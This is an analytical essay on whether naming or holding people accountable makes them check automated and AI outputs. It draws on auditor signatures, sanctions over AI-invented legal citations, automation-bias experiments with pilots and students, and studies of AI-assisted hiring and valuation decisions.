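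Cunningham and colleagues found that any immediate effect on audit quality or fees showed up only on certain measures, against certain comparison groups or for certain kinds of company. A large general effect of naming should have appeared more consistently. But they describe their evidence as initial, and an effect that depends on partners building public reputations could take years to appear.

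The difference between Britain and the United States could mean that signing works better than being listed in a database. A partner who signs has to act when approving the audit, while a partner in the American system may leave the form to someone else. But the companies, regulators and years studied also differ, so these papers cannot isolate the effect of signing.

Another paper called *What's in a Name?*, about reputation and monitoring inside audit firms, gives a theoretical reason why naming one partner could reduce checking by the others. When only the firm's name is public, the partners share a reputation, so each has a reason to check the others' work. If one partner gets the credit and the blame, the others have less to gain from checking. The net effect on quality is then uncertain, even if the named partner tries harder.

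### Signing first: a result that failed

A signature costs almost nothing, and organisations have been attracted to the idea that a small change to it could alter behaviour. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported such an effect in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end*. In their laboratory experiments, people who signed a declaration of honesty before filling in a form reportedly cheated less than people who signed afterwards. In a field experiment, they reported that car insurance customers who signed at the top of a form declared about 10% more miles than those who signed at the end. Because higher mileage can mean a higher premium, the researchers interpreted this as greater honesty.

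Everyone in the insurance comparison signed, so it tested where people signed, not whether they gave their names. The proposed explanation was that signing first makes people think about honesty when they need to. A company might apply the same reasoning to AI review by showing the recruiter the recommendations only after she signs a promise to check them.

The original researchers later repeated the study with others. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested the idea in new ways, with 4,559 participants, and one close repetition of a laboratory experiment, with 1,235. Signing first had no effect on honesty in any of them. According to the paper, several government agencies had adopted the practice since the original study.

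The following year, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. For example, the reported mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000, whereas in real data fewer people drive very long distances than ordinary ones. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021.

The failed replications would be reason enough to discard the result even if the data had been genuine. They are also a reason to ask for evidence when a vendor or compliance department claims that a well-placed signature box will make reviewers more careful. They do not show that signatures never matter, because no participant expected the other side to read the form closely and object.

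### What a lawyer's signature certifies

American lawyers sign under much more demanding conditions. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion and similar paper in a federal civil case, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. By presenting the paper to the court, the signer certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that their legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A judge can impose sanctions for a breach.

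This arrangement has all four components of accountability from the laboratory research. The lawyer is identifiable, a judge will evaluate the filing and can demand an explanation, and consequences may follow. The audience is also critical, because the opposing lawyers have a professional interest in finding mistakes. The duty covers the process as well, since a lawyer who never looked up the cases has not made a reasonable inquiry, even if all the cases are real.

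*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first well-known failure of this duty involving generative AI. A passenger was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who used ChatGPT was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague at his firm signed the brief. Judge Kevin Castel found that the colleague had read none of the cited cases. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, the two men continued to defend them and gave the court purported copies of them.

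The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that he based the bad-faith finding on "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. The penalty was partly for how the lawyers behaved after the mistake came to light.

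Since then, there has been another example of a person signing work that someone else did. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a series of New York rulings on court papers that carried a lawyer's typed signature and a leftover sentence offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The lawyer had let other people use his electronic court filing login to submit papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court held that he could not delegate his duties under Rule 11.

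Other lawyers took part and still did not check. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a lawyer in Louisiana learned from a law clerk that his first draft contained invented quotations. He asked the chatbot Claude, which he had used to write the brief, to correct them, and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The lawyer had a legal duty to check the output and specific evidence that it was unreliable, but he left the checking to the chatbot that had produced it.

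In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer kept filing false citations despite the immediate threat of sanctions. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases in one of his briefs did not exist. By his own account, he had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After Judge Katherine Failla ordered him to explain himself, his explanation contained another false citation, as did a further brief he submitted before the hearing. She concluded that he "was not dissuaded by court orders or the threat of sanctions" (quoted in Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*). In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

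A signature can also support a false claim that someone has checked. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York lawyer signed two briefs containing invented cases and later told the court that she manually compared citations with the original sources. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes the judge's reply that any such check would have revealed the fakes instantly. The court sanctioned her $2,500. It could test her account by looking up whether the cited decisions existed. An employer would find it harder to disprove a recruiter's claim to have considered a CV carefully.

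Judges, whose names carry the most authority in a courtroom, have also issued orders with material fabricated by AI. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order containing a nonexistent appeal decision and declarations from fictitious people after a law clerk used a generative AI tool. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court removed the judge from the case in October 2026. A state judge in Oklahoma acknowledged that ChatGPT had supplied two nonexistent cases for one of his orders.

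### What the number of cases can show

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the total was 2,334 in late November 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers.

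Vaquill downloaded the American entries on 12 October 2026 and counted 4 involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. The database marks 116 of these 587 entries as having led to a professional sanction. It gives a sum of money for 158 of the 587, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38, but those sums include awards of the other side's legal fees as well as penalties. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts Can Standardize a Response* (2026) puts the total recorded monetary sanctions at more than $1.15 million.

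One reading of these figures is that a personal duty backed by real penalties did not work. Rule 11 applied throughout, and every lawyer who filed an invented case in federal court after June 2023 could have known about *Mata*. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who has studied the lawyers in the database, notes that the problem continued despite judges' orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The check these lawyers skipped was also unusually easy, since looking up a citation to see whether the case exists takes a minute or two, far less than judging whether an applicant is suitable. If accountability did not reliably make lawyers do that, an employer has little reason to expect that naming a responsible person will be enough to make people do harder checks.

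The duty did not prevent every failure, and *Flycatcher* shows that even direct pressure from a judge can fail with a particular person. But these cases cannot show how often the duty works. The database contains only failures, because a lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it leaves no court decision behind. Charlotin also states that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings.

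In 2025, 633,000 civil cases were pending in federal courts, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, or about 3,000 for every American entry involving a lawyer that year. The comparison is rough because some of the entries come from state courts. It is also not an error rate, because one case can produce many filings, lawyers wrote an unknown share of them with AI, and some invented citations will have gone unnoticed. The rise from 14 entries to 207 could mean that lawyers were checking less, but it could equally mean that many more of them were using AI or that judges had learned to look for its mistakes.

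The largest group in the database other than lawyers is people who represent themselves, with 885 entries in Vaquill's count. Those entries don't show what lawyers would do without a duty to sign, because people who represent themselves in federal court must sign their papers too, and Rule 11 applies to them. They also lack legal training and may not know how to look up a case.

The consequences may also have been too mild or too unlikely to test deterrence fairly. Judge Failla said she had to find subjective bad faith before imposing sanctions on her own initiative, so a lawyer who was only careless might avoid them. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, acting as local counsel, took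 responsibility for the filing's errors but said he had received it at the last minute. A lawyer who expects such an outcome may reasonably see little risk in signing at short notice.

The number of new cases then began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 recorded so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools rather than to the sanctions. If he is right, lawyers could be checking no more than before and missing fewer mistakes only because the tools make fewer.

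Part of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a worldwide total of 712 at the end of December 2025. Adding Robert's figures for 2026 brings this to 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total. Those 232 are probably earlier cases that Charlotin found later, and he has had the least time to find cases from the most recent quarters.

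A judge can easily detect a nonexistent case, but a real case that does not support the argument, or that a higher court has overturned, can pass as ordinary legal writing. Hicks notes that free software can now confirm whether a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to know whether it supports the point. A lawyer who fears sanctions could run every citation through such a tool, stay out of the database and still submit a brief with serious errors.

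Some courts are now making the certification more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one set of court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule about AI but decided against it. Researchers could use differences like this to make the kind of comparison that Cunningham and colleagues made for auditors. They could draw random samples of filings from courts with and without the new wording, from before and after it took effect, and read every cited case. This would let them count errors that nobody reported, as well as filings that contained no errors.

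## Experiments with accountable operators of cockpit and other automation

In a simulator, researchers decide when the automation will fail, so they can count how often the operator notices. Court records don't allow a similar count because they omit the invented cases that lawyers caught before filing. A few experiments have used simulators to test whether accountability makes operators more careful, and the results conflict. Students held accountable for their performance made fewer errors, but imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect.

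### Professional pilots

Kathleen Mosier, who worked on the NASA flight task with Skitka, published the pilot experiment with her colleagues in 1998. The participants were pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They flew simulated flights in which the automation created opportunities for both omission and commission errors. The researchers varied the accountability demands on the pilots, but this made no significant difference to their performance.

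The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors than the rest. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already described this pattern in both students and commercial pilots.

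The researchers did not choose which pilots would feel accountable, so some other difference between the two groups, rather than feeling accountable, could have made these pilots check. For example, conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

Suppose 20 of 40 pilots are habitual checkers who catch 80% of the automation's failures, and the other 20 catch 40%, whatever the experimenter tells them. Sixteen of the habitual checkers say they feel accountable, and so do four of the others. The pilots who feel accountable will then catch 72% of the failures on average and the rest 48%, even though feeling accountable doesn't change how many failures anyone catches. If the experimenter instead divides the pilots into two groups with equal numbers of habitual checkers, and holds only one group accountable, both groups will catch 60%. Mosier's group found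 the same pattern.

Causation could also run the other way. If researchers ask about accountability after the flight, a pilot who has just caught a false warning may be more inclined to say they felt accountable throughout.

The comparison between the groups that the researchers set up is better evidence about cause, but it does not prove that feeling accountable is useless. It tested the researchers' demands, which may not have changed how the pilots felt. Suppose feeling accountable helps a pilot catch 24 percentage points more failures, but the demands make only one extra pilot in ten feel that way. The group would then catch only 2.4 points more on average, and a small experiment would probably miss the improvement.

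The recruiter's employer faces the same gap between imposed and felt accountability. It can record her name and tell her that she will have to explain her decisions, but she may not feel any more answerable for them. Automation could widen this gap. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that automated decision tools can lead operators to give up their sense of responsibility because they see the automation as in charge. The recruiter might accept that she is formally answerable and still think of the ranking as the software's decision.

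The pilots' memories also cause a problem for judging people on their reasoning. When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. A pilot who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning might sincerely recall other signs of a fire. The recruiter might likewise recall reading a CV that she never opened, so her employer would need to compare her explanation with a log of the CVs she opened.

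### Students who answered for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students in an experiment published in 2000. Cummings reports that participants had to justify their strategies and results in a computerised flight simulation. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability reduced omission and commission errors and improved overall performance.

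The improvement in overall performance suggests that the students did not avoid commission errors just by distrusting everything the aid told them.

What the students were accountable for also seems to matter. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance had a reason to watch the instruments, because a missed event would count against them. The finding does not support making people accountable for other parts of the job, such as speed or steering. Steering already took most of the students' attention in the flight task that Skitka's group used, so a student who expected questions only about steering would have had reason to look at the gauges even less.

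The recruiter would have a similar reason to neglect the CVs if her manager asked only how many applications she had processed.

Telling people to check seems to achieve little. Skitka tested this in another experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some that they *could* verify the aid's directives and others that they *must*. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives and the second 3.31, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive did not help either.

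Teaching students about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, worked better. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives. But neither this training nor the other measures reduced omission errors. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have done so, because it appeared with the aid's directives and so was absent when the aid failed to report an event.

That experiment shows that people can receive a clear rule to verify and still follow about half of the wrong directives. A company policy that tells the recruiter to check every recommendation could fail in the same way. If she expected someone to ask whether she had checked, she would have another reason to follow the policy. However, Skitka did not vary accountability in the experiment, so it cannot show whether accountability works better than training.

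That reason would help only if people follow wrong directives because they have not looked at the other evidence. Skitka tested this with a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Seventy students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario that differed in how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if they followed the gauges.

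The average was 0.01, so the students as a group did not favour the computer. They usually followed whichever source was more reliable. Some versions made a mistake more dangerous by placing the nearest airport far away, but this did not change their choices overall. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had probably followed wrong directives because they did not check the other instruments, which is the weak form of automation bias.

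If she is right, accountability could reduce these errors by giving people a reason to look. But the students in the written scenario had both readings in front of them and no joystick to control, so they may have weighed the evidence more evenly than they would have in flight. Some students also leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, which the averages don't show.

### An unreliable aid in a combat search

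Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested whether accountability protects people from a particularly poor aid. They gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task. Mistakes in such tasks can mean attacking one's own side or failing to recognise an enemy. The students had help from an automated aid, which was 60% reliable for some of them and 80% reliable for others. The researchers made some students accountable and compared them with the rest.

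A person who always follows an aid will be wrong 40 times in 100 if the aid is 60% reliable and 20 times in 100 if it is 80% reliable. The students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, which suggests that they relied on it to some extent. But this difference disappeared among the accountable students. They may have looked more carefully for themselves, so the aid's reliability mattered less.

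This result is encouraging, but the experiment was small. If the researchers divided the students evenly, there were only 13 in each combination of aid and accountability, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference between the two aids among the accountable students. The total number of errors could also hide a change in the kind of error, since a student who became reluctant to call anyone an enemy would attack fewer friends but miss more enemies.

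Both aids were also much less reliable than the one in Skitka's flight task. An operator soon notices that an aid is wrong 20% or 40% of the time, and accountability may then encourage them to act on that knowledge. The recruiter's software is wrong only 6% of the time, so she has far fewer chances to learn that she needs to check it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about obviously unreliable software than about software that is rarely wrong.

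### Working alongside a computer partner

In most of these experiments, the automation advised a person who made the final decision. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, instead studied people who worked beside an automated partner. Each participant ran one simulated hospital while a computer agent ran another. Treating a patient required a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, and took 45 or 60 seconds. Participants could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff back about as generously as they did. Every four minutes, the heavier workload switched to the other hospital.

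Wilkins analysed the results of 40 participants, mostly students in their early twenties. Half read in their training slides that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards and that they would have to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a hard-drive fault had stopped the computer from collecting data, and Wilkins left an unplugged drive next to it to make this believable. Everyone then played for 16 minutes.

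| Average result | Expected an interview | Believed nothing was being recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients the participant treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated by both | 137.55 | 135.8 |
| Felt prepared to justify decisions (out of 7) | 5.55 | 5.95 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically reliable, but they largely reflect the same change, because participants who lent more staff had fewer left to treat their own patients, while the agent could treat more. When the participant expected an interview, the two hospitals together treated only about two more patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

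Wilkins interprets the extra lending as a sign that accountable participants cared more about the whole system. But the participants may also have expected an interviewer to approve of cooperation, or found it easier to justify than keeping staff for themselves. This would resemble the results of Tetlock and colleagues, whose participants moved towards an audience's views when they knew them. Wilkins did not tell participants what the expert would prefer, but they could have guessed.

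The study is evidence that people treat an automated partner differently when they expect an interview, but not that they check it more carefully. It did not measure whether accountability helps people catch errors, because the agent made no recommendations for participants to verify and Wilkins planted no mistakes in its work.

*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), which appears to describe the same experiment, provides some evidence that accountable participants took longer to make decisions. However, they did not report a higher workload than the other group or feel better prepared to justify themselves. People can spend more time on a task without finding more errors, as the studies of signed peer review showed.

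Because of the story about the broken hard drive, the two groups differed both in whether they expected an interview and in whether they thought the computer was recording what they did. The accountable participants may have behaved differently because others could trace their decisions, because they expected to explain them, or both. The recruiter's employer would have the same trouble telling which measure had helped if it introduced detailed logs and monthly interviews at the same time.

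Wilkins also suggests that accountability could direct people's attention to the parts of a system that most need it. For example, an operator of an unmanned aircraft cannot follow everything the aircraft does, so the organisation might hold them accountable for navigation. The student flight experiment fits this idea, since accountability for accuracy made students more accurate. But an operator who concentrates on navigation may pay less attention to everything else.

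### Why students responded and pilots did not

One explanation for the conflicting results is that the pilots already felt accountable. Airline pilots are used to answering to their employer and to regulators, so an experimenter's demands may have added little. Students taking part for course credit have much less at stake, so expecting to justify their decisions could affect them more.

However, not all of the pilots felt accountable, and those who did not made more errors. These pilots had room to improve, but the researchers' demands did not detectably improve the performance of the group as a whole. Either the demands did not make these pilots feel accountable, or feeling accountable did not reduce their errors. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the demands to only some pilots, then asking all of them before the flight how accountable they feel.

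Professional experience may also have made the pilots' habits harder to change. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, note that expert pilots can recognise a situation from past experience and respond by intuition where a beginner would have to analyse it, but warn that such shortcuts can fail when pilots have to interpret electronic data. Unlike a student who has just learned the task, a pilot may respond to a warning out of habit, without stopping to consider how the decision will look later.

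If the recruiter has years of experience, this would be bad news for her employer, because she would resemble the pilots more than the students. But the pilots and students also did different tasks, with different automation. The experiments cannot show whether experience caused the difference, because nobody gave both groups the same flights and accountability demands.

The presence of an experimenter could have made accountability more effective with the students. According to Wilkins, researchers in the earlier studies posed as authority figures and stayed in the room, and people are more likely to comply when an authority figure is nearby. Wilkins therefore acted as a research assistant who knew little about the study, and accountability still affected how much participants shared staff. This suggests that accountability can change behaviour without an authority figure watching, although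 participants still expected an expert to question them later. The result is weaker evidence about the student flight experiment, because sharing staff is so different from finding a failed gauge.

The students may have checked their instruments because a researcher was sitting nearby. If so, putting the recruiter's name in a record would not reproduce the effect, because she usually works without her manager beside her. A scheduled conversation with her manager might reproduce it if the students checked because they expected to justify their decisions.

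Short sessions could also make accountability look more effective than it is in everyday work. Wilkins's study took about 45 minutes, and Wilkins notes that no research on automation has established how long the effects of accountability last. A student can concentrate for an hour because an interview is coming, but the recruiter has to review applications every day. If nobody asks about her decisions for weeks, she may reasonably stop expecting questions.

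Accountability improved accuracy in the ten-month forecasting tournament, so the effect may not always fade. But the forecasters learned how their predictions turned out, so the recruiter's employer may need to regularly review a sample of her decisions and tell her the results.

The pilots and students may also have had to answer for different things. The student experiment held people accountable for accuracy or overall performance, while a general demand on the pilots might have been less effective if it left them unsure what the researchers would ask. Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for how they interacted with the automation were more likely to verify it. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable made them check, but it suggests that researchers could test a more specific demand, such as asking pilots to explain how they confirmed each warning.

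It is also possible that accountability affects pilots and students equally. The same effect can produce a non-significant result for pilots and a significant one for students, particularly in small experiments. To show that accountability works better for students, researchers would have to compare the size of the effect in the two groups directly.

There are also fewer independent experiments than the number of publications suggests. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, describe two groups of participants and report that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias. Four researchers, including Mosier and Skitka, wrote both this paper and the 1996 summary of the student and pilot experiments. The two papers probably describe much of the same data, so they should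 not count as separate confirmations. Mosier and Skitka also co-wrote *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994), a one-page paper on the same question.

These researchers tested accountability, and none of their published results shows the effect of a name by itself. Wilkins's experiment cannot show it, because its two groups differed both in whether they expected an interview and in whether they believed the computer was recording them. A name may also add little in a laboratory where a researcher greets each participant and watches them sit down at the computer. To isolate the effect of a name, an experimenter would have to lead all participants to expect the same questions, but only some to believe that the questioner would know who they were.

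## Experiments with people checking AI recommendations and documents

The recruiter checks software that ranks job applicants, which is very different from flying a simulated aircraft or identifying targets. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested accountability on a task much closer to hers. They asked 93 people to choose applicants using a dashboard that made mistakes, and told some of them that they were responsible for the selection under data protection law. These people reported feeling more responsible than the others, but they showed no reliable increase in checking and did not choose better applicants.

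### Choosing applicants from a dashboard

Most participants were psychology students, and only ten had any human resources experience. They imagined themselves as recruiters filling two posts, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants.

The dashboard's first screen showed its rating of every applicant. Participants could click on an applicant to open an overview of their background, and click again for detail pages on education, abilities and personality. At a further level, they could read a transcript of the applicant answering a chatbot's questions about their personality. The researchers planted three errors for each post. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".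 Participants could discover these errors only in the overviews and detail pages, so opening those pages is a good measure of whether they checked the ratings.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three sets of instructions. The control group read only how the dashboard worked. The warned group also read that AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The responsibility group instead read about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. They also read that they had a duty to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

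Kupfer and colleagues describe this as a test of responsibility, but it also tests accountability because the students expected to be asked questions. The accountability was mild, since the instructions did not mention a name, a person who would ask the questions, or any consequence of a poor answer. A student could have assumed that the questions would be one more page of the questionnaire.

| Average result | Control (28 people) | Responsibility (32 people) | Warning (33 people) |
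|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first post | 8.32 | 10.47 | 15.18 |
| Detail pages opened, second post | 8.43 | 9.91 | 14.76 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first post (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.16 | 4.39 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second post (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.39 |
| Own rating of their decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.16 | 4.26 |

For the first post, the responsibility group opened 2.15 more detail pages than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.90 to 8.20. The data fit any true effect in that range reasonably well, from less checking than the control group to about twice as much. The warned group opened 6.86 more detail pages than the control group, with an interval from 0.67 to 13.05, so chance is a less likely explanation. For the second post, the warned group's lead in detail pages was similar but not statistically reliable. They did read more of the chatbot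 transcripts, but they could not have found the planted errors there.

Neither group chose better applicants than the control group. All three groups chose more than four suitable applicants out of five on average, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also scored the students' final choices, not the number of planted errors each student noticed. A student who noticed that an applicant was overrated could still have lost the point by choosing another unsuitable applicant instead.

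Across all participants, those who opened more detail pages tended to choose better applicants (correlations of 0.49 for the first post and 0.34 for the second). This has the same weakness as the comparison between pilots who felt accountable and pilots who did not, because people who open more pages may also be better at judging applicants. For the first post, the warned group opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the control group but did not choose reliably better applicants. They still rated their own decisions more highly. If a warning led the recruiter to open more CVs, she might also become more confident without catching any more errors.

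The evidence that the instruction made people feel more responsible is also weaker than the scores suggest. Participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the GDPR. The responsibility group scored 3.50 and the control group scored 2.64. But only the responsibility group had just read about that law, so they may have agreed more strongly because the reason was familiar to them.

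Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an effect. One is that responsibility for the decision process improves performance but responsibility for the outcome does not. This does not fit their instructions very well, since the students expected questions about their reasoning. The other is that everyone in an experiment expects some evaluation, so the control group already felt accountable. That seems more plausible, and it would mean that the experiment understates how much accountability could help a recruiter who normally works unobserved.

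Both sets of instructions told people to verify, but only the warning gave them a reason to think there were errors to find. Kupfer and colleagues suggest going beyond a warning by planting errors in the system and pointing them out to people who miss them. They cite earlier research in which experiencing a system's failures changed behaviour more than reading about them did. Planting errors would also let the recruiter's employer count how many she catches.

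### Why groups of about 30 can miss a moderate effect

The students differed greatly in how much they checked. The number of detail pages a student opened typically differed from their group's average by about ten (the standard deviation). Researchers often express an effect as a fraction of the standard deviation, called *d*. A moderate effect of *d* = 0.4 would be about four extra pages here, an increase of nearly 50% over the control group's average.

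Even if the instructions had no effect, two groups of 30 students would not open the same number of pages on average, because one group might happen to include more students who open many pages. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2/30), or about 0.26 standard deviations. That is roughly two and a half pages. A difference is usually considered statistically significant only if it is at least about twice the standard error, so the responsibility group would have had to open about five more pages on average than the control group.

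If accountability really added four pages, the measured difference would usually be less than five, and an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about a third of the time. Comparing several groups requires a stricter threshold, which lowers the chance further. With 100 people in each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, and the experiment would detect the effect about 80% of the time.

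Kupfer and colleagues calculated that 90 participants would give the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.4. The chance is lower for the comparison that matters here, which is between two groups of about 30 people each.

The result therefore leaves open whether accountability has an effect and whether warnings work better. The interval for the responsibility group includes 6.86 pages, the measured effect of the warning. For the first post, the warned group opened 4.71 more pages than the responsibility group, but students varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. The data do make it unlikely that the responsibility instruction more than doubled the number of detail pages people opened.

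### Higher stakes with nobody to answer to

Some researchers have raised the stakes of a wrong answer instead of asking people to explain themselves. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recruited 302 people through Prolific, a website where people complete paid studies. In the first version of the paper, they claimed that pressure improved how people used AI advice, but in the revised version they report mixed effects and say they did not find consistent benefits.

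Each participant read 24 hotel reviews and decided whether a real guest had written each one or someone had made it up. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the basic condition, they earned a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. In the payment condition, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, so the difference between a right and a wrong answer rose from $0.50 to $1.30. In a third condition, they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

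The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. It rose slightly when the AI gave no explanation and fell slightly when ChatGPT supplied one. When people were right at first and the AI then gave wrong advice, they kept their own answer less often under the threat, by about 6% without an explanation and 8% with one from ChatGPT. However, the threat was not a statistically reliable predictor of this behaviour.

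Haduong and Smith also tried highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's answer. With this highlighting, the threat of a loss made people more likely to accept correct advice but didn't change their resistance to wrong advice. Highlighting had made people less receptive to correct advice in the basic condition, so the threat mainly removed that disadvantage. The time limit had clearer effects. Under it, people answered in about 20 seconds, relied more on the AI and were less accurate.

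The task may explain why the extra effort under the threat of a loss achieved so little. Without help, people identify fake reviews in this collection only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants could not look up the guest's booking or check any other evidence, and ChatGPT could have written an equally fluent explanation for the opposite answer. The recruiter can open the CV and see whether the applicant has a licence, so extra time should help her more.

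Haduong and Smith's experiment also tested stakes rather than accountability. A worker whose pay falls automatically after a wrong answer has something to lose but does not have to explain the answer to anyone. Kupfer and colleagues tested the effect of having to give reasons, with no consequences attached. Neither experiment compared people whose names were on their decisions with people whose names were not.

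Stakes and accountability could lead to different behaviour. If the recruiter loses money for each wrong decision, she does best by following the software whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. If she has to explain each decision, she also has to consider which choice will sound reasonable, and following the software might sound more reasonable than disagreeing with it, even when the CV supports her view.

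### More reliance when people must justify themselves

An accounting experiment suggests that accountability can make people rely on an algorithm more. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for small paid tasks, to estimate the value of a house they imagined owning. Half needed the estimate to decide whether to sell the house. The other half had to report it on a small business loan application, where they could expect a lender to examine it.

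After giving a first estimate, they received a second one from either an online valuation algorithm or a human estate agent. They could then revise their own. Some participants also learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate to within $5,000. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − adviser's estimate)

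The advice was always 6% below the person's own estimate, so someone who first valued the house at $300,000 received advice of $282,000. If they then settled on $291,000, they had moved halfway and scored 0.5. Ignoring the advice scored 0, and adopting it completely scored 1.

When people did not know how accurate the algorithm was, the average weight was 0.53 for those deciding whether to sell and 0.72 for those filling in the loan application. For the $300,000 house, these weights correspond to reductions of about $9,500 and $13,000. When people knew the accuracy rate, the weights were 0.65 and 0.70. Knowing that the algorithm was usually right increased reliance among people deciding whether to sell, but not among those filling in the loan application.

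Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people writing for a lender preferred the algorithm because it seemed objective. In a further experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human adviser more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate did. If they are right, the recruiter might follow the software more closely once her name is on the decision, because "the system scored him at 41%" sounds impartial.

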